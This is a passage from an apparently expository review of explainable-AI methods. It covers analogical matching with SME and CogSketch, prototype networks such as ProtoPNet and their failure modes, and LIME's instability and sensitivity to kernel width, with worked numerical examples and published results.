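Given the correct objects, the analogical system beat three of the six other systems. Given raw images, it beat two, and the best of the six found two thirds more relations than it did. All the systems did worse when they had to find the objects themselves, but some scores fell less than others. For example, the network Zoom-Net scored 50.69 with correct objects, below the analogical system, and 21.37 with raw images, above it. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of matching, because the systems didn't all detect objects in the same way.

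When only the top answer counts, the system scores 32.26 with correct objects and 8.91 with raw images. Forbus and colleagues think researchers should always report this score, since people usually want one right answer, but they couldn't find it for the other systems. This score also matters most for explanation, because the matching trace justifies the top answer.

Chen and Forbus claim that their system needs several orders of magnitude fewer examples than purely neural systems, but their experiment doesn't show this. The system learned its relations from the whole training set, as the others did. It went through the set only once, while the others went through it 7 to 30 times, and it did so without specialised chips. Its object detectors still needed ordinary neural training.

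In the 2025 paper, the same general design is tested on simpler images. It is called the Hybrid Primal Sketch, after David Marr's "primal sketch", an early theory of vision in which later processing starts from edges. Various vision programs produce outlines and labels, and CogSketch turns them into facts.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, analogical learning reached 54.9% accuracy from 10 examples of each digit and 85.03% from 500, with little improvement beyond that. LeNet-5, a neural network from the 1990s, reached 99.2% after 20 passes through the full set of about 6,000 examples per digit. Forbus and colleagues stress that LeNet-5 did no better than chance with fewer than 1,000 examples. This is weak evidence for analogy, because a network that learns nothing from hundreds of digits may have had poor training settings.

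The system's clearest success is on a set of pictures from children's coloring books, with 19 categories and only ten pictures in each. A version that breaks each drawing into parts at three levels of detail got 37.37% right, compared with 29.47% for plain analogical learning and 21.05% for ResNet50, a neural network already trained on other images. This is an advantage when examples are scarce, although the best version still gets more than 60% wrong.

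The paper also reports a pilot study on 490 food-web diagrams, in which arrows show which organism eats which. The task was to list every predator-prey pair. The score, F1, combines the share of reported pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that the system reports. The hybrid system, whose neural components have fewer than a billion parameters in total, scored 56.0%, ahead of GPT-4o mini (51.4%) but well behind Gemini 2.0 Flash (76.7%). Adding the hybrid system's output to GPT-4o's prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 66.7% to 75.9%, but doing the same for Gemini 2.0 Flash made little difference.

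This pilot is evidence about reliability but not about matching, because the system connected arrows to organisms by how close together they were. Forbus and colleagues contrast their methods with neural networks that "hallucinate", yet about 42% of the pairs their system reported were wrong. Newer models have superseded all the networks in these comparisons, so the gap between this kind of system and the best available is probably wider now.

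### Where the trace ends

Suppose the system reports "person wears pants" for a photograph in which the "pants" are a shadow. The trace shows which generalization the system chose, which facts matched, and how CogSketch calculated the sizes and positions. It also contains the fact isa(object-2, Pants), but no reason for it. Faster-RCNN computed that label using a large number of weights and provides only a confidence score with it. Explaining the label would require a post-hoc method, such as one that scores pixels by their effect on the label.

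The shape facts can mislead when Mask-RCNN finds no outline for an object, because CogSketch then describes the bounding box instead. The trace may then include the claim that a garment is highly rectangular, even though only its bounding box is.

In tests, the system misses about 48 of every 100 true relations when it is given the correct objects, and about 84 when it uses its own detections. So roughly 36 of the 84 misses appear only when neural networks supply the objects.

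### Does the encoding do the hard work?

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) objected that SME starts from hand-coded descriptions and so skips what they call high-level perception, the process of making sense of complex data in conceptual terms. As Turney (2008) summarises their view in *The Latent Relation Mapping Engine*, the person who writes the descriptions does most of the hard work before matching begins. If that is right, a matching trace explains the easier part of the decision.

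In *The computational modeling of analogy making*, French (2002) describes how SME can map the solar system onto the atom and infer that electrical charge causes the electron to revolve around the nucleus. The description of the atom includes the electrical attraction between nucleus and electron but omits their gravitational attraction. French says it is hard to know what SME would have concluded if someone had included it. A trace of the match would not reveal the omission.

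SME's developers replied in *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (Forbus, Gentner and colleagues, 1998) that their descriptions usually contain irrelevant and misleading facts as well as useful ones, and that other programs had written the descriptions in several projects. They also made the same criticism of Copycat, a program from Hofstadter's group that solves puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does aabbcc change to?" Copycat builds its own descriptions of the letter strings, but its designers set by hand how easily one concept can stand in for another.

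The reply has become stronger over time, though the "automatic" descriptions have often been only partly automatic. Gentner and Forbus say that for the past two decades SME has worked mostly on descriptions computed by other systems. But Turney noted that in 2008 people using CogSketch still had to pick out the parts of a sketch and label them. Mitchell's *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a system built on CogSketch and SME that solved 56 of 60 problems on a standard test of visual reasoning. People had divided the images into objects beforehand, and the programmers had supplied the list of attributes and relations to look for.

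Because the 2021 system uses a detector instead of a human labeller, nobody could have tailored the facts about the 1,000 test photographs to the desired match. This is a good but incomplete answer to the concern about tailoring, since Chen and Forbus still designed the vocabulary, including the four sizes and the six relations of position. Forbus and colleagues also acknowledge that the experimenter assembles a custom set of vision programs for each experiment.

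Automation makes decisions harder to explain. A person who writes "the pressure in the beaker is greater" can tell a reader why, but there is no comparable explanation when Faster-RCNN outputs "jeans". A neural network now does part of the hard work, and that part of the decision is as opaque as any other network's output.

Chalmers and colleagues also claimed that perception and matching cannot be separated even in principle, so a separate module for producing descriptions would not meet their objection. Forbus and colleagues themselves describe an experiment that shows how closely the two interact. People who compared an ambiguous creature with one that had three prongs on its hand said that both had three, while people who compared it with a four-pronged creature said that both had four. In Mitchell's verbal example, whether "bridge" should be an object, an attribute or a relation depends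 on whether one is comparing the Golden Gate Bridge with another structure or with a politician who promises to be a bridge to the next generation.

The developers accept that perception and matching interact, but argue that separate programs can take turns. PHINEAS, a 1980s program that learned physical theories by analogy, used a first match to generate questions, added the answers to the description, and ran SME again. The 2021 detector instead detects, encodes and matches in a fixed order, an arrangement that Forbus and colleagues had called a straw man in 1998. If the network labels a skirt as jeans and every stored case then matches badly, the system doesn't run the network again. The fixed order does make the trace simpler to read, because the facts stay the same throughout the match. A system that revised its descriptions would also have to record each revision and the reason for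 it.

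## Prototype networks: matching inside a neural network

In Chen and Forbus's image system, neural networks label the objects and separate programs do the matching. A prototype network does both jobs. It compares regions of a new image with prototypes, which usually come from regions of training images, and picks the class whose prototypes match best. It compares them as lists of numbers and never produces facts such as "the garment is small".

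*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, and tested it mainly on photographs of 200 bird species. The group, which included Rudin, points out that ProtoPNet uses its explanations to classify the image rather than creating them afterwards. This is true of the numbers in the explanation, but the pictures people see suggest more than the numbers establish.

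### From photograph to species

ProtoPNet begins with a backbone, the layers of an ordinary image-recognition network. The backbone turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of latent patches. Each patch is a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version, and its place in the grid corresponds to a 32 by 32 pixel square of the photograph.

A prototype is a list of the same length as a patch. Each species has 10 prototypes, so the bird network has 2,000. For every prototype and every patch, the network subtracts one list from the other, squares the differences and adds them up. The result is the squared distance, d². The network then converts this distance into a similarity:

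similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)).

Log is the natural logarithm, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match (d² = 0) scores 9.21, a d² of 0.1 scores 2.40, and a d² of 1 scores 0.69. The score rises steeply as a match becomes nearly exact.

For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities. It multiplies these by weights and adds them up to get a total for each species. Suppose there are just two species with two prototypes each:

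| Prototype | d² to the closest patch | Similarity | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| red-bellied woodpecker, head | 0.1 | 2.40 | red-bellied |
| red-bellied woodpecker, wing | 1 | 0.69 | red-bellied |
| downy woodpecker, head | 0.5 | 1.10 | downy |
| downy woodpecker, wing | 0.25 | 1.61 | downy |

If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, the totals are 3.09 for red-bellied and 2.71 for downy, so the network classifies the bird as a red-bellied woodpecker. Training starts with a weight of -0.5 for the other species, which would give totals of 1.74 and 1.16. A later stage pushes the negative weights towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted the network to rely less on reasoning such as "this is a downy woodpecker because it doesn't look like a red-bellied one".

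In an example from the paper, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 for a head prototype and 4.392 for a wing prototype. If ε is 0.0001, those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.0014 and 0.012.

The design loses little accuracy. With six backbones, ProtoPNet correctly classified 76.1% to 80.2% of cropped bird photographs. Its accuracy ranged from 3.5 points below to 2.9 points above that of the same backbones without prototypes.

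### How a prototype gets its picture

Training first adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together. The goal is for the network to classify photographs correctly, and for each photograph to have a patch close to a prototype of its own species and no patches close to prototypes of other species. At this stage, a prototype is a list of numbers that doesn't correspond to any photograph.

Training then replaces each prototype with the closest latent patch from any training photograph of the same species, making it an exact copy of that patch. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this replacement leaves a correct answer unchanged if the prototypes move only a short distance and the correct species scored far enough above the others.

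To draw the prototype, the software takes the 7 by 7 map of similarities between the prototype and its source photograph and enlarges it to the photograph's size. It then draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values. It marks the matching region of the new photograph in the same way, and the two regions side by side make up the explanation "this looks like that".

### Exact scores, inferred resemblance

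The distances, similarities, weights, totals and identity of the training patch in this explanation are all exact. Deleting the red-bellied head prototype from the example lowers that species' total from 3.09 to 0.69 and changes the answer to "downy woodpecker". ProtoPNet therefore passes Gao and colleagues' test that the parts of an explanation should also be parts of the computation. Because the last step is a plain sum, a reader can see each prototype's contribution to the total without a separate attribution method.

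The network's squared distance between two bird heads does not identify what they have in common. A distance of 0.1 is a sum of at least 128 squared differences, none of which has a name, whereas the Structure-Mapping Engine's trace gives the name of the relation that two things share. The network also does not compute the score from the contents of the two rectangles alone. Someone who sees the heads side by side will probably still conclude that the network matched them because they look alike, perhaps because both have a red crown, and will assume that the score came from what is inside the rectangles.

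*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 papers on prototype networks and lists as an open problem that a match doesn't show whether the network compared shape, colour or texture. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) addresses this by using a separate method to explain ProtoPNet's prototypes after training, although ProtoPNet was supposed to make such post-hoc explanations unnecessary. LucidPPN, described in *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2025), instead builds the distinction into the network, with some prototypes that use only greyscale texture and others that use only blurred colour.

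### Matches that people cannot see

*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi et al., 2021) argues that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if the network rates two regions as similar exactly when a person would. In the paper's two experiments, the network matched some regions that look different to people and failed to match some that look alike.

In the first experiment, the researchers took a photograph in which the network had matched a head prototype to the bird's head. They changed pixel values by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice, and chose the changes to lower the similarity at the head and raise it elsewhere. The network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the head had received, and still named the right species.

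They repeated this on 200 photographs that the network had classified correctly, trying the five best-matching prototypes in each. They moved at least one prototype in 99.5% of the photographs with one backbone and 93.0% with another. This criterion was easy to meet, since moving one of the five to any other patch counted as a success. Training the network on deliberately altered images reduced the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%.

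An attacker needs detailed access to the network to find such changes, and ordinary neural networks have the same weakness. The second experiment is more worrying because it needs no attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random, saved the photographs of those species with heavy JPEG compression, which leaves traces that people barely notice, and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. Accuracy was 80% to 82% when the test photographs had the same pattern of compression, but 45% to 50% when none of them had the heavy compression.

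The photographs of the other 100 species were the same in both tests, so the whole drop came from the species with compressed training photographs. Accuracy on those species must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points. The network had learned to recognise them largely by their compression traces, but its explanations showed matching bird parts and did not show that compression mattered.

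Compressing a random half of all training images fixed most of this. Accuracy was then 75% to 77% on the mixed test photographs and 76% to 78% on the originals. But this only helps people who already suspect that compression is the problem. Hoffmann and colleagues worry most about medical imaging, where images may come from several devices and a doctor may not be able to tell that a match makes no sense.

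In both experiments, the distances were correct and the network used them. The mistake lay in reading a small distance as a visible resemblance.

### Rectangles in the wrong place

The rectangles can mislead even when the two regions look alike. A latent patch has a definite place in the grid, but its numbers depend on a much larger part of the photograph, called its receptive field. *This actually looks like that* (Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues, 2024) gives the receptive field of ResNet-50, a common backbone, as 427 by 427 pixels, which is larger than an entire photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. A rectangle around the bird's head shows where the best patch lies in the grid, but pixels anywhere in the photograph may have affected the score.

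Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, test how much a prototype's match depends on pixels outside its rectangle. They find the best-matching prototype, draw its rectangle, and alter only the pixels outside it, searching for the changes that weaken the match most. If the rectangle contained everything the network used, the match score would stay the same. In one of their examples, the score falls by 75%, and in another, a change to the background moves the rectangle to a different part of the picture.

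The test searches for the most damaging changes, so it shows how much the outside pixels can matter, which may be more than they usually do. As a remedy, Sacha and colleagues propose showing the network each photograph a second time during training, with everything outside the highlighted region masked, and penalizing any change in the similarities.

The enlarged map can also mislead. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) reports that the imprecise regions drawn by ProtoPNet and a related network, ProtoTree, can create a false impression of bias. For example, a rectangle that includes some of the background can make the network seem to rely on it. In a test that deletes pixels, SmoothGrad and another method for scoring individual pixels identified the relevant regions more faithfully. So feature attribution can be the better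 way to find which pixels produced a match, even in a network that is interpretable by design.

Djoumessi and colleagues instead changed the backbone. Their Proto-BagNet limits each patch's receptive field to 33 by 33 pixels, so the region shown in the explanation is exactly the region that determined the patch's numbers. They tested it on detecting drusen, small deposits under the retina, in retinal scans 496 pixels on a side. They also averaged each prototype's five best matches, because drusen can appear in several places.

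To check the explanations, the researchers blanked out everything except the five regions that best matched each of the 10 prototypes. These regions cover at most 22% of a scan. The AUC, which measures how well the network separates diseased from healthy scans (1 is perfect), barely changed, from 0.9918 to 0.9916. When they also blanked out the regions that matched disease prototypes, the predicted probability of disease in diseased scans fell by 0.42 on average. In 40 scans that an eye doctor had marked by hand, 84% of the highlighted regions contained drusen.

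This is strong evidence that the highlighted regions are the ones that matter, but the network made more mistakes than ProtoPNet. It got 96.8% of test scans right, compared with 99.8%, and missed about 15 of the 248 scans with drusen, compared with one. The task also suits small receptive fields, since drusen fit inside a square of 33 pixels. Recognising a bird may require seeing how its parts relate across a larger area, and Djoumessi and colleagues acknowledge that the best receptive field size depends on the task.

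### Ten prototypes on one region

If an explanation lists ten prototypes and all ten match the bird's head, it offers one piece of evidence rather than ten. Researchers call this prototype collapse.

In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace the similarity between a class's prototypes to a known effect called neural collapse. Late in training, a classifier tends to compress all the internal vectors for a class towards their average, because this makes the classes easier to separate. Prototypes that follow those vectors end up pointing in the same direction. Earlier networks added penalties for similar prototypes, but Jia and colleagues argue that the classification objective can outweigh these penalties.

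Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP) prevents all of a class's prototypes from becoming the same by requiring them to be directions at right angles to one another. For each direction, the network measures how far each patch extends along it, squares the result, takes the highest value in the grid and multiplies it by a learned weight. Training can set a weight to exactly zero, which removes the prototype. Each class starts with 10 prototypes, and most bird photographs end up using three.

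The table gives results for the bird photographs with a ResNet-50 backbone. Consistency measures how reliably a prototype matches the same body part in different photographs, and stability measures how reliably it still matches that part after noise is added.

| | ProtoPNet | AMP without right angles | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 84.0 | 85.2 | 88.4 |
| Consistency | 56.0 | 65.0 | 76.8 |
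| Stability | 42.0 | 44.2 | 49.2 |

Removing the right-angle constraint eliminates more than half of the gain in consistency over ProtoPNet. The improvement in stability is much smaller. Neither measure directly tests for collapse, because ten prototypes that all stayed on the head would score well on both. Jia and colleagues also report that 50 people rated AMP's explanations above ProtoPNet's on criteria including how distinct the regions were.

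Prototypes at right angles to each other can still match the same place in the photograph, because one patch's vector can have large components in several directions. AMP therefore also penalizes prototypes whose regions overlap. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the scores of all prototypes to add up to 1 at each place in the grid, so a patch that strongly supports one prototype can give little support to any other. OPAL's prototypes are also at right angles, but they are fixed before training begins.

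These repairs weaken the link to the training photographs. A ProtoPNet prototype is identical to a patch from one of them, whereas an AMP prototype is a direction, and the software later finds the training patch that best illustrates it. OPAL's prototypes are coordinate axes that don't come from any photograph, and its explanation consists of regions in the new image. Carretero and colleagues call these regions the exact evidence for the decision, but they locate the regions by scaling up grid positions, so the objection about receptive fields applies too.

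### How many matches settle a decision

Even if every match were visible and every rectangle accurate, a list of the best matches might not be enough to determine the answer. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, show this with an imaginary network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. It has five prototypes:

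| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| royal yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The totals are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network classifies the bird as a royal penguin. An explanation that shows only the best match would be "because it has a royal beak", with a similarity of 8. Suppose another photograph has the same scores except for 6 on the emperor beak and 7 on the emperor neck patch. The royal beak is still the best match, at 8, so the explanation is the same. But the emperor total is now 137, so the network classifies this bird as an emperor penguin.

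An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about the internal vectors that guarantees the answer. One way to find such a set is to add prototypes in order of similarity, checking each time whether the answer holds in the worst case. If the only fact is that the royal beak scores 8 and is the best match, every other similarity could be anything from 0 to 8. This fact is not enough, because scores of 8 for both emperor prototypes would make the answer emperor.

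The second fact is that the emperor neck patch scores 3, so the three remaining similarities can be at most 3. In the worst case for the royal penguin, the emperor beak scores 3, the back and belly scores 3, and the crest scores 0. The totals are then 81 for emperor and 95 for royal, so the two facts guarantee the answer. The second fact helps because its low score limits the remaining ones, but an explanation that showed only evidence for the royal penguin would have left it out because it concerns a feature of the emperor.

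Guaranteeing a real network's answer takes far more facts. ProtoPNet usually shows 10 prototypes, but Soria and colleagues found that a guarantee took 239 on average for bird photographs. The average was about 25 for cars, 78 for cats and dogs, and 288 for flowers. It was below 10 only for handwritten digits, at 8.8. They conclude that nearly all the original explanations for the networks they tested are misleading, in the sense that another set of scores could fit the same explanation and lead to a different answer.

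They also tried using the geometry of the latent space. If a patch is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from another, the patch must be between 4 and 6 away from the second. A single fact can therefore limit many others. For small images with only one latent patch each, this reduced the average number of facts needed from 41 to 9. For birds, it raised the average to more than 10,000, because each fact now concerned one prototype and one of 49 patches. When the network had misidentified the bird, the method needed all 98,000 possible facts.

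A follow-up, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extends the method to ProtoPNet's successors. Many of these measure similarity differently, although 8 of the 14 related models that Li and colleagues list still use ordinary distance. For the bird photographs, adding prototypes in order of similarity gave these results, where ± shows the spread across photographs:

| Network | Main difference from ProtoPNet | Accuracy (%) | Facts needed |
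|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | | 83.9 | 314 ± 218 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | each prototype has its own width | 81.4 | 95 ± 211 |
| ProtoPool | species share prototypes | 82.5 | 67 ± 44 |
| TesNet | compares angles, not distances | 86.8 | 58 ± 156 |
| PIP-Net | few weights, none of them negative | 82.7 | 18 ± 38 |

PIP-Net's 18 facts are few enough for a patient person to read, and its accuracy is close to ProtoPNet's. For flowers, however, PIP-Net needed at least 103 facts on average. ProtoPNet's figure also depends on the particular network, and was 239 in one paper and 314 in the other.

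These counts probably overstate how much information real photographs need. The guarantee has to hold even when every unlisted prototype simultaneously takes the value that counts most against the answer, whether or not a photograph could produce that combination. A real photograph of a woodpecker is unlikely to match another species' heads, wings and feet almost as well as its own best match while not matching the rest of its own species' prototypes at all.

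It also has to rule out 199 other species. Someone who only wants to know why the network chose a red-bellied woodpecker over a downy woodpecker needs far fewer numbers. If the weights between species are zero, 20 similarities, 10 for each species, are enough to answer that question exactly. The 10 best matches often nearly all belong to the winning species, and a display of only those matches then leaves out most of the 20 numbers.

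## LIME: a linear model fitted around one prediction

Unlike a matching trace, an explanation from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) comes from outside the model. LIME changes the input many times and records how the output responds. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and by January 2025 more than 21,000 papers had cited theirs, according to a review of LIME's variants by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), *Which LIME should I trust?*

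LIME explains a prediction by fitting a surrogate model, a much simpler model that imitates the network only on inputs near the one in question. The surrogate's coefficients serve as the explanation. LIME uses only the network's outputs, so it works on any kind of model.

### The algorithm

LIME starts with features a person can recognise, such as columns in a table, words in a text, or regions of similar neighbouring pixels in a photograph, whether or not the network uses them. It then makes many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of features removed. To remove a feature, it deletes a word or fills an image region with grey or the region's average colour. In a table, it usually divides each column into four ranges and treats a feature as removed when the new value falls outside the original value's range.

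LIME runs the network on every copy and fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from the features that are present. Formally, it looks for

the g in G that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here f is the network, and f(z) is its output for an altered copy z, typically the probability of one class. The list z′ has a 1 for each feature that z keeps and a 0 for each that it loses. G is a family of simple models, usually linear, and g(z′) is the output of one of them. L is the sum of the squared errors over all the samples, each weighted by π(z). Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it zero for models that use at most K features and infinite for all others, so the explanation has at most K coefficients. LIME chooses the K features with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fits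 their coefficients by weighted least squares.

The weights come from a closeness kernel:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

D(x, z) is the distance between the original input x and the copy z, and σ is the kernel width. A copy identical to the original has a weight of 1. The weight falls with distance, and it falls faster when σ is smaller.

### The two loan networks again

Suppose the bank applies LIME to the refused loan application. The features are income and debts, and removing one means resetting it to the typical applicant's value. The first network subtracts 0.3 for low income and 0.3 for high debts, while the second subtracts 0.6 only when both occur. If D² is the number of features reset and σ is 1, the four possible samples are:

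| Income | Debts | First network | Second network | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| applicant's | applicant's | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| typical | applicant's | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| applicant's | typical | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| typical | typical | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.14 |

If LIME uses each of the four samples once, a linear model fits the first network exactly, with a coefficient of −0.3 for each feature at any kernel width σ. For the second network, each coefficient is −0.44, but this value depends on σ. When σ is very large, the samples count equally and the coefficients are −0.3, as in the first network. When σ is very small, the coefficients approach −0.6, which is the effect of having one problem when the other is already present.

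A narrow kernel can therefore distinguish two networks that look identical under a wide one. The quality of the fit can distinguish them too. With equal weights, the linear model accounts for all the variation in the first network's outputs but only two thirds of the variation in the second's. A bank that reported the coefficients without the fit would omit this evidence that income and debts interact.

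### Three windows, three importances

LIME's explanation depends heavily on the neighbourhood, as an even simpler model shows. The model outputs 1 when x is at least 3 and 0 otherwise, and the input is x = 4. The samples are equally weighted whole numbers in a window around 4, and the explanation is the slope of the best-fitting line. This version uses x directly, as some implementations do, instead of dividing it into ranges.

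| Window | Samples | Outputs | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ± 1 | 3 to 5 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 4 ± 2 | 2 to 6 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 ± 4 | 0 to 8 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.15 |

The slope for the middle window is 2 / 10 = 0.2. The numerator is the sum of each sample's offset from 4 times its output: (−2 × 0) + (−1 × 1) + (0 × 1) + (1 × 1) + (2 × 1) = 2. The denominator is the sum of the squared offsets: 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10.

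All three slopes are correct, but none is the single correct measure of x's importance. The first shows that a change of one unit would not have mattered. The second and third describe the average trend over wider ranges. No single step changes the output by 0.2 or 0.15, because the output jumps by 1 between 2 and 3 and is flat everywhere else. As with Madsen and colleagues' definition of faithfulness, a claim about x's importance is incomplete unless it specifies which changes it covers.

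### What the coefficients establish

A LIME explanation shows that a simple model approximates the network's outputs on a particular set of samples, with a certain error. It doesn't show how the network computes those outputs. Two programs could produce the same outputs, one by comparing x with 3 and the other by looking up x in a stored list of answers, and LIME would give the same slopes for both.

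Knowing about a model's outputs can still be valuable. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation pointed to a flaw not revealed by the model's accuracy, and the researchers could confirm it by counting words.

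The LIME paper also tested the method on decision trees and logistic regressions that used at most 10 words for any review, so the words LIME should find were known. LIME's lists of 10 words contained more than 90% of them. This is good evidence that LIME can find the relevant features of simple text models when it is given plenty of samples (15,000 here). The experiment didn't test whether the coefficients are the right size, or whether LIME does as well on a large neural network.

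Knab and colleagues sort the complaints about LIME into five kinds: explanations that are not local enough, surrogates that fit badly, results that are hard to read, instability, and slowness. They list 48 variants that address these problems but often make something else worse.

### Different runs, different features

LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this the most frequent criticism of the method. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 samples per run, and asked for the top five of 30 features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed between runs.

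The problem was worse for a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 features (25 measurements at 24 points in time). Zhou and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists as the number of features they share divided by the number of distinct features across both. Two lists of five that share two features, for example, overlap by 0.25. The top-five lists from repeated runs overlapped by an average of 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another, so a doctor who ran LIME twice would usually have seen largely different reasons for the same prediction.

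S-LIME checks whether the leading candidate feature is far enough ahead of the next one that a fresh set of samples would probably give the same order. If not, it draws more samples, though no number of samples can settle the order of two features that matter equally. S-LIME raised the overlaps to 1.0 and 0.78, but its limit was 100,000 samples instead of 1,000, so an explanation could take up to 100 times as many runs of the network.

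A variant called DLIME uses groups of similar training examples instead of random samples. It needs access to the training data, and *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that it may approximate the model badly where examples are few. Users can also fix the random seed to make every run identical, but the explanation still depends just as much on one arbitrary draw.

### How wide the neighbourhood should be

Drawing more samples doesn't help with choosing the kernel width. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) prove that the coefficients shrink to zero as the width does, and show that their signs can change as the width varies between very small and very large values. For a model trained on wine data, one feature counted for the prediction at some widths and against it at others.

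LIME's default width for tables is √(0.75d), where d is the number of features. With this width and the default formula, a sample that differs from the original in every feature has a weight of exp(−2/3), or 0.51, about half the weight of a sample that differs in none. The default therefore defines "local" broadly. Garreau and von Luxburg consider it satisfactory because it avoids the small widths at which coefficients vanish or behave erratically.

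*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the consequence with a model that outputs 2*b*² when *a* is above 0 and −*b*² otherwise. With *b* fixed at 2, the output is 8 or −4. LIME gave *a* the same importance at every distance on a given side of 0, although one would expect *a* to matter more close to 0, where a small change could reverse the output's sign.

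LIME's explanation also depends on how it divides each column into ranges. Suppose a model multiplies x by a constant, x varies evenly from −10 to 10, and the input is slightly above 0. LIME compares the average x in the input's range with the average in the other ranges. With four ranges, these averages are 2.5 and about −0.8, so x gets a substantial coefficient. With five ranges, both averages are 0, so the coefficient is also 0, even though the model uses only x. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this effect in an experiment with 10 features. Using no ranges avoids the effect, but LIME can then no longer report that a value between, say, 1.5 and 7.8 was important.

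According to *BayLIME* (2020), the best available strategy for choosing a kernel was to try several settings and see whether the explanations made sense. This tests faithfulness poorly because it favours explanations that match what the user already believes. OptiLIME instead chooses a width automatically by trading stability against fit. That width may still not suit the user's question. For example, a window of ±4 would be too wide for someone who wanted to know about a change of one unit. CBR-LIME looks up similar earlier cases and reuses their settings, so it depends on someone having found good settings for those cases. Reporting the results at several widths takes little extra computation, because LIME can reweight the same samples without running the network again, but the reader then has several explanations to interpret.

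Weighting samples also doesn't move distant ones closer to the input. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found in *GLIME* that the distance between LIME's altered photographs and the original was typically about 0.7 times the distance between the original and an all-black image. Their alternative draws samples near the input, for example by adding small random changes. Its explanations became stable after 200 to 400 samples, while LIME's top-20 lists still overlapped by only about 0.4 after more than 2,000.

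Tan and colleagues attribute LIME's instability to tiny weights. By their formula, a photograph with 10 of its 20 regions removed has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. However, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes a default distance measure that gives the same photograph a weight of about 0.5, so this diagnosis may not apply to the standard software. Sampling nearby also changes the question from what happens when a region disappears to what happens when its pixels change slightly. A very local line can also mislead. In the example from Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, a line fitted near the input gave b a positive influence when a was between −0.4 and 0, although raising b lowers the output there. The fit had included samples from the other side of the boundary.

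### Samples unlike any real data

Tabular LIME draws each feature separately, even if two features are closely related in the training data. It may therefore run the loan network on an applicant with no income and a large mortgage. Image LIME uses photographs with flat patches, which may never have appeared in a network's training data. The network's outputs for such inputs affect the coefficients, but they may reveal little about how it treats real cases. Knab and colleagues cite work on time series in which the choice of replacement values strongly affected LIME's performance. Zhou and colleagues cite researchers who built models whose LIME and SHAP outputs hide a feature that the models rely on.

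Several variants, including MeLIME and GMM-LIME, fit a second model to real data and draw realistic samples from it. This requires suitable data, and the second model's errors carry over into the explanation. Realistic sampling can also undermine one of LIME's best properties. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that default tabular LIME gives a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, to any feature that doesn't affect the network's output. Their proof relies on LIME drawing the features independently. If the samples preserve the link between income and rent, the linear model may give weight to rent even when the network doesn't use it, because rent helps approximate a curved response to income. Using SHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory, involves a similar choice between independent and realistic samples.

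### Regions that are not the network's features

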